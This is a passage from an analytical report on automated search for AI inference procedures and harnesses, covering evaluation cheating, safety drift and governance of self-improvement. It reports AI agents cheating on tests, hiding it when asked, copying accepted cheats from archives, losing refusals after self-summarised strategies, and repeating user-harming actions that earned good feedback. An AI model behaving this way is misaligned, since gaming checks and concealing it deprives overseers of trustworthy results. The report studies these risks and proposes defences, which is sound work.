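The last column is only a rough guide. A model may cheat more or less often when designing procedures than in Gray Swan's scenarios, and the rates are uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its 20-round figure could be anywhere between 21% and 80%. But a single cheat matters more in a search than in ordinary work, because the search selects it if it raises the score enough.

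Asking the designer whether it cheated is an unreliable check. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in all its capability evaluations. A Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates for five models in cybersecurity tests, from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models did not always admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning did not always reveal it.

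### Cheats that stay in the archive

Designers usually read an archive of earlier programs, so they could copy a successful cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a similar situation with teams of coding agents. Each programming problem came with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code for specific test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' programs, usually labeled as accepted or rejected.

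Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from knowing how code was accepted. When Vaid told single agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team that had an empty record and were not told this. A designer in a search has much the same information, since it knows that the score decides which program wins.

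Many searches have a single designer that reads its own past work. When agents saw an accepted cheat presented as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 cheated, compared with all 84 when the same cheat was presented as a teammate's work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent later ones. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record also cheated. An archive that keeps failed programs as lessons could also lead agents to cheat. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might help, but Vaid leaves that question to future work.

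Starting each round with a fresh agent may also limit the spread of cheating. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A fresh start would offer less protection if the designer read the old code itself rather than only notes.

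Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends a lot on the task.

These experiments probably overstate the problem for procedure search. No program could pass the faulty test without cheating, but a designer model can usually raise its score legitimately. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and most agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the choice of designer model may matter more than the design of the archive.

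### Losing safe behavior without changing the weights

A search can also weaken behavior that its objective leaves out. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software repairs for three rounds and summarize useful strategies from its attempts. They then added the strategies to the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged, and tested the model on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code.

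| | Without strategies (%) | With strategies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 |
| Successful attacks | 0.6 | 20.6 |

In the remaining 25% of cases, the model apparently tried to help but did not produce working harmful code. The strategies came from ordinary software repair, not from an attempt to weaken the model's refusals. Because the comparison was with an empty memory, it doesn't show whether these particular strategies caused the loss of refusals or whether any long passage of coding advice would do the same. The loss is equally serious for anyone deploying the agent, whichever explanation is right.

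Shao and colleagues gave seven models a record of past actions and the feedback on them, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback even though they harmed the user or the business. For example, a service agent offers refunds nobody asked for because past refunds led to good ratings. The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the experiment shows that models will follow a misleading record but not how often real records are misleading.

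Searches over whole programs may also add tools, which creates security risks. When agents wrote and reused their own tools, the tools had potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. Agents also failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time. Shao and colleagues also tested workflows optimized by AFlow, and they report safety problems in all four kinds of system they studied, those that changed weights, memory, tools or workflows. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) now includes this kind of drift in its assessment of frontier models.

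AutoTTS and Meta-Harness measured accuracy and the use of computation or context but not refusals, so their results don't show whether safe behavior changed. It could change if, for example, the code that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote to delete old messages also deleted a user's instruction not to touch certain files.

Even a simple voting rule could undermine refusals. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 99% of attempts, and a procedure samples 64 branches and ignores any that contain no answer. The chance that at least one branch complies is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or 47%, in which case the vote would submit an answer from a complying branch. The same rule is sensible for mathematics because it keeps malformed outputs out of the vote. The risk arises only if someone uses the procedure for requests that the model ought to refuse.

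### What fixed weights and readable code protect against

The risks are small for AutoTTS as published. If the software restricts a controller to the five actions, the controller can at worst submit a wrong answer or waste tokens. A program that can rewrite prompts and run commands has far more ways to cause harm, and most of the large accuracy gains came from programs of this kind.

Because the model's weights are fixed, removing a procedure restores its original behavior. But a procedure can change that behavior while it is in use, as the fall in refusals shows. A safety test of the model alone is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under a new procedure.

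Readable code is a strong safeguard for a small controller, because a reviewer can work out everything the controller might do. It is a weaker safeguard for a harness of up to 1,000 lines, and weaker still for the text inside the harness. The instruction in the terminal harness for the agent to clean up after itself looked reasonable, and the designer identified a possible problem only after running the harness. The software-repair strategies would probably have looked harmless to a reviewer too.

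Undoing a change is harder in larger systems. Restoring an old harness doesn't bring back a file that an agent has deleted. In Strategist, procedures can call older ones from a shared library, so a faulty component may remain in use after someone withdraws the procedure that introduced it.

Testing is the most practical safeguard for open programs. About 20 harmful requests would reveal a fall in refusals from 99% to 54%, but ruling out smaller losses takes more requests. If the model refuses all of 300 representative requests, the true failure rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. That test takes little compute compared with a search that runs thousands of live answers, and only the winning procedure needs it. The requests should stay out of the search, because a designer that can study them may fix only those cases.

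## What cheap improvement means for judging and governing models

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before deciding how to release them. Users may later run a model with a better inference procedure than the testers had, and searching for one can cost less than a hundred dollars. If developers can also use models to improve other models cheaply, AI progress may speed up, leaving less time to test each new model.

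### Tests that underestimate a model

The argument that safety tests underestimate models has four premises:

1. A test measures a model together with a procedure and a budget.
2. A better procedure would make the same model clearly better at dangerous tasks.
3. Someone could find that procedure after release, at a price many people can afford.
4. The testers neither tried a comparable procedure nor left a margin for one.

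Hardly anyone disputes that a test measures the model and the procedure together. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that a single score from a single set-up cannot fully describe what a frontier model can do. OpenAI's ratings take the set-up into account. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates Astra's hacking ability as Critical, meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

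Evidence that procedures can make a large difference is older than automatic search. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five ways to improve a finished model: tools, prompting, scaffolding (an older word for much of the harness), choosing among several solutions, and generating data. It converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to have the same effect. For example, if a prompting method raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, and a model trained with six times the compute scores 60% without it, the gain is six. Most of the methods had gains of more than five, and some more than 20.

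Davidson and colleagues ran no new experiments, and each of their factors applies only to the tasks it was estimated on. A method with a factor of five on word problems may not help with hacking at all. When two methods fix the same mistakes, their combined factor is smaller than the product of their separate factors.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) has more direct evidence from security tasks. It rescores completed runs as if they had had a lower spending limit, so the model and the run stay the same. On Cybench, a collection of hacking-contest problems, success rose with spending, but very unevenly. The extra money generally paid for longer exploration, more commands and more chances to recover. On BOTS v1, a set of defensive investigations, extra spending and tool use brought no meaningful improvement. Extra computation may therefore help attackers more than defenders, but two benchmarks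 are too few to establish that. The method may also exaggerate the effect of spending, because an agent that knew about a low limit might have planned for it.

The cost of a search depends on what it has to find. The $40 AutoTTS search is a poor guide to the cost of improving attacks on computer networks, because its controllers mostly save tokens and need short answers to vote on, which such attacks don't provide. Searches over whole harnesses are more relevant. The cheapest one for command-line tasks cost Miyai and colleagues $30, but long attacks would cost more to run. Testing 60 harnesses on 50 tasks at $2 per run would cost $6,000, which is still affordable for a criminal group and trivial for a government.

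A search also needs practice tasks that a program can score, and hacking contests supply plenty of them. Much of the work on a biological weapon would need a laboratory to show whether a step had worked, so automatic search is less of a concern there. The risk also depends on how people get access to the model. A developer can watch for misuse and cut off users when it serves a model over the internet, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

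### When the testers already have a good procedure

One reply is that the missing capability is usually small. On GAIA, designer models that started from a working research agent raised its score by less than a point, and repeated attempts often did as well as a search with the same budget.

Starting from the best public harness does reduce the problem, because testers who start from a bare command loop leave much more improvement for others to find. But this reply is less convincing for unfamiliar tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at new games when it could write its own tools, and breaking into an unfamiliar network may be more like those games than a well-known benchmark.

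The matched-budget results are less reassuring than they first appear, because an attacker can spend more than the testers did. If plain repetition works as well as a search, the attacker can just keep trying. An attacker can usually tell when a break-in has succeeded, so the relevant measure is coverage rather than the accuracy of a vote. The table shows how easily a short test can miss a rare success, assuming independent attempts.

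| Success rate per attempt (%) | Chance that ten test attempts all fail (%) | Chance that 100 later attempts include a success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 39 |
| 1 | 90 | 63 |
| 2 | 82 | 87 |
| 5 | 60 | 99 |

If a model's attacks succeed 2% of the time, it would most likely fail all ten attempts in a small test, but an attacker who used it 100 times would probably break in at least once. This assumes that attempts are independent. Real attempts are less so, because the model fails every time on some targets and a defender may notice the early failures.

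The argument is sound for tests that use a small budget or a basic harness, on tasks where success is easy to recognize. It is much weaker for tests that already combine a good harness with many attempts.

### Curves, searches and margins

The simplest improvement to evaluation is to publish a curve of capability against computation instead of a single score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends this, along with describing the procedure in full and comparing generations of models over the same range of computation. It cites the UK AI Security Institute for the last point. Newer models may make better use of a large compute budget, and a test at one small budget would miss this. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is only a lower bound on capability.

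Testers can complete one set of runs at a high budget and then recalculate the results at lower limits, as *Beyond Success Rate* does. This adds the lower budgets to such a curve with almost no extra compute. Testers still need the high-budget runs for the top of the curve, which matters most for safety.

Testers can also search for better inference procedures themselves, keeping some of the dangerous tasks for a held-out test. They should use the same amount of compute on plain repeated attempts and report whichever result is better. They should also block the designer model's access to the scoring code, because some models cheat often. Even a careful search gives only a lower bound on what the tested model can do, because somebody else may search for longer or use a better designer.

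A safety margin allows for improvements that the testers did not find. Suppose they expect that procedures developed while the model is in use will improve it as much as five times the training compute would. They could then ask whether a model trained with five times the compute would cross the danger threshold, and if so apply the safeguards now. The factor is hard to choose. The figures from Davidson and colleagues come from 2023, and today's models and harnesses already include many of those methods. A large margin would put expensive restrictions on some harmless models, while a small one might not cover a good new harness.

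Monitoring a model in use depends less on estimating its abilities correctly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI now requires a system that examines every token during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and it adds about 20% to compute use. OpenAI had no such monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. It misjudged the model's general ability, rather than what a harness found later could add, but the same monitoring would help in both cases.

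### The case for acceleration

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster even with a fixed stock of chips. The argument can be put as four premises:

1. AI can do the research that improves AI software.
2. Better software gives the laboratory better AI researchers, or more of them on the same chips.
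3. This extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.
4. Nothing else, such as computation for experiments or human judgment, holds the process back.

A standard growth model makes the condition on difficulty precise. Let S be the level of software, measured by how much AI work it gets from the same chips, and let E be the research effort. Then

growth rate of S = k × Eᵃ / Sᵇ

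where k is a constant, a is how strongly effort raises the growth rate, and b is how quickly improvements become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to S, so the growth rate is proportional to Sᵃ⁻ᵇ. Progress accelerates if a is greater than b, or in other words if the return on research, r = a/b, is above 1. (The r in the earlier calculation of shrinking gains was a different quantity, the ratio of one round's gain to the last.)

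Small differences in r greatly change how long improvement takes. Suppose a is 1 and the first doubling of S takes a year. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, then take 5.8 years if r is 1.25, ten years if r is 1, and about 25 years if r is 0.8.

Estimates don't settle which of these is closest. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum post, reviews estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They give substantial probability to values above 1, but their wide ranges also include lower values. Research effort is hard to measure, partly because counting papers in one field misses ideas that came from another. The post therefore argues for targeted experiments rather than more analysis of the same data.

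### The case for bottlenecks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will set the pace at which it changes society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues see this as a reason to reform the slow steps, such as by testing more drugs in computer simulations, rather than to dismiss AI's potential.

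This is mostly a claim about what happens after AI improves. r could still be above 1, since a laboratory's models could improve rapidly while hospitals and courts change slowly. Slow adoption in hospitals may do little to reassure someone worried about hackers or about losing control of a model.

Kapoor and colleagues also object to the acceleration argument itself. Most tests of whether AI can improve AI use tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended research. If people keep doing the open-ended work, that work limits the speed of the whole process. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before suggests that this limit still leaves room for a large speed-up, but it doesn't show that the speed-up will keep growing.

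Procedure search mainly supports the premise that AI can do the research, and only for an especially easy part of it, in which people chose the goal and a program scored every candidate within minutes. The Epoch AI experiment is a closer test of the premise because agents had to invent a new training method, and they did much worse.

The evidence on feedback is weaker. AutoTTS lets the same chips answer more questions, but its controllers can't help the designer write research code. Only one system has published figures for successive rounds. Its gains shrank over five rounds, but that is too little evidence to determine r for AI research as a whole.

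Replay removes one bottleneck, the cost of experiments, but only for procedures that leave the reasoning unchanged. Researchers still have to pay for a training run to test a new training method, so AutoTTS is only slight evidence for general acceleration.

### What triggers a new assessment

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lists AI self-improvement among the abilities the company tracks. A model reaches the High level if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and also during development for a Critical model.

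The 2025 framework also covers new agent systems that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. A major new harness from OpenAI could therefore lead to a new assessment, but a customer's harness for a released model would not automatically do so, even if it made the model equally capable.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the ratings for self-improvement. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical forum post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator, while biology had two and cybersecurity had three. The omission is serious because the company that would have to slow down also decides whether it has reached the threshold.

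OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, which Constantin reports no longer fits the systems the company is building. The OpenAI documents that followed focus on training and release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out controls for research, internal use and external release. Giving a released model a new harness involves no training run and doesn't move the model to another of these stages.

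Anthropic once had a rule that came closer to covering harnesses. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full reassessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and in methods of drawing out a model's abilities, even if the model hadn't changed. Six months is a long interval now that a search for better procedures can take an afternoon, but a fixed schedule doesn't depend on the developer noticing each new one.

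The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk. By default, these are models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions models that train other models as a possible source of such risk. A harness search doesn't add to the count of training operations. However, a model below the threshold can still be designated as having systemic risk, and the tools it can use are among the criteria. The duty to manage risks continues after release, so a developer would have to respond to evidence that new harnesses had made its model dangerous. But the Act doesn't list a change of harness as a trigger for new tests.

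### Waiting before using a new model for research

Laboratories are pursuing automated research while asking for limits on it. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists both an automated AI researcher and ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop among the company's goals. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP.

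As a voluntary experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's CEO (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement. For the law, Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency extend the period.

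*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The table gives the median delay.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

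These figures are very uncertain. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. In Anthropic's trial, the wait starts when the company trains a new model. So if procedure search found a better harness that made an existing model much more useful for research, the company could use the two together immediately.

The proposed law has a similar gap. It would restrict using a new model to improve future frontier models, but an inference procedure improves a model that already exists. A rule based on measured research ability would cover both cases, because it would apply to the model and harness together. The rule would need a reliable test, with enough attempts and a good enough harness to avoid underestimating that ability.
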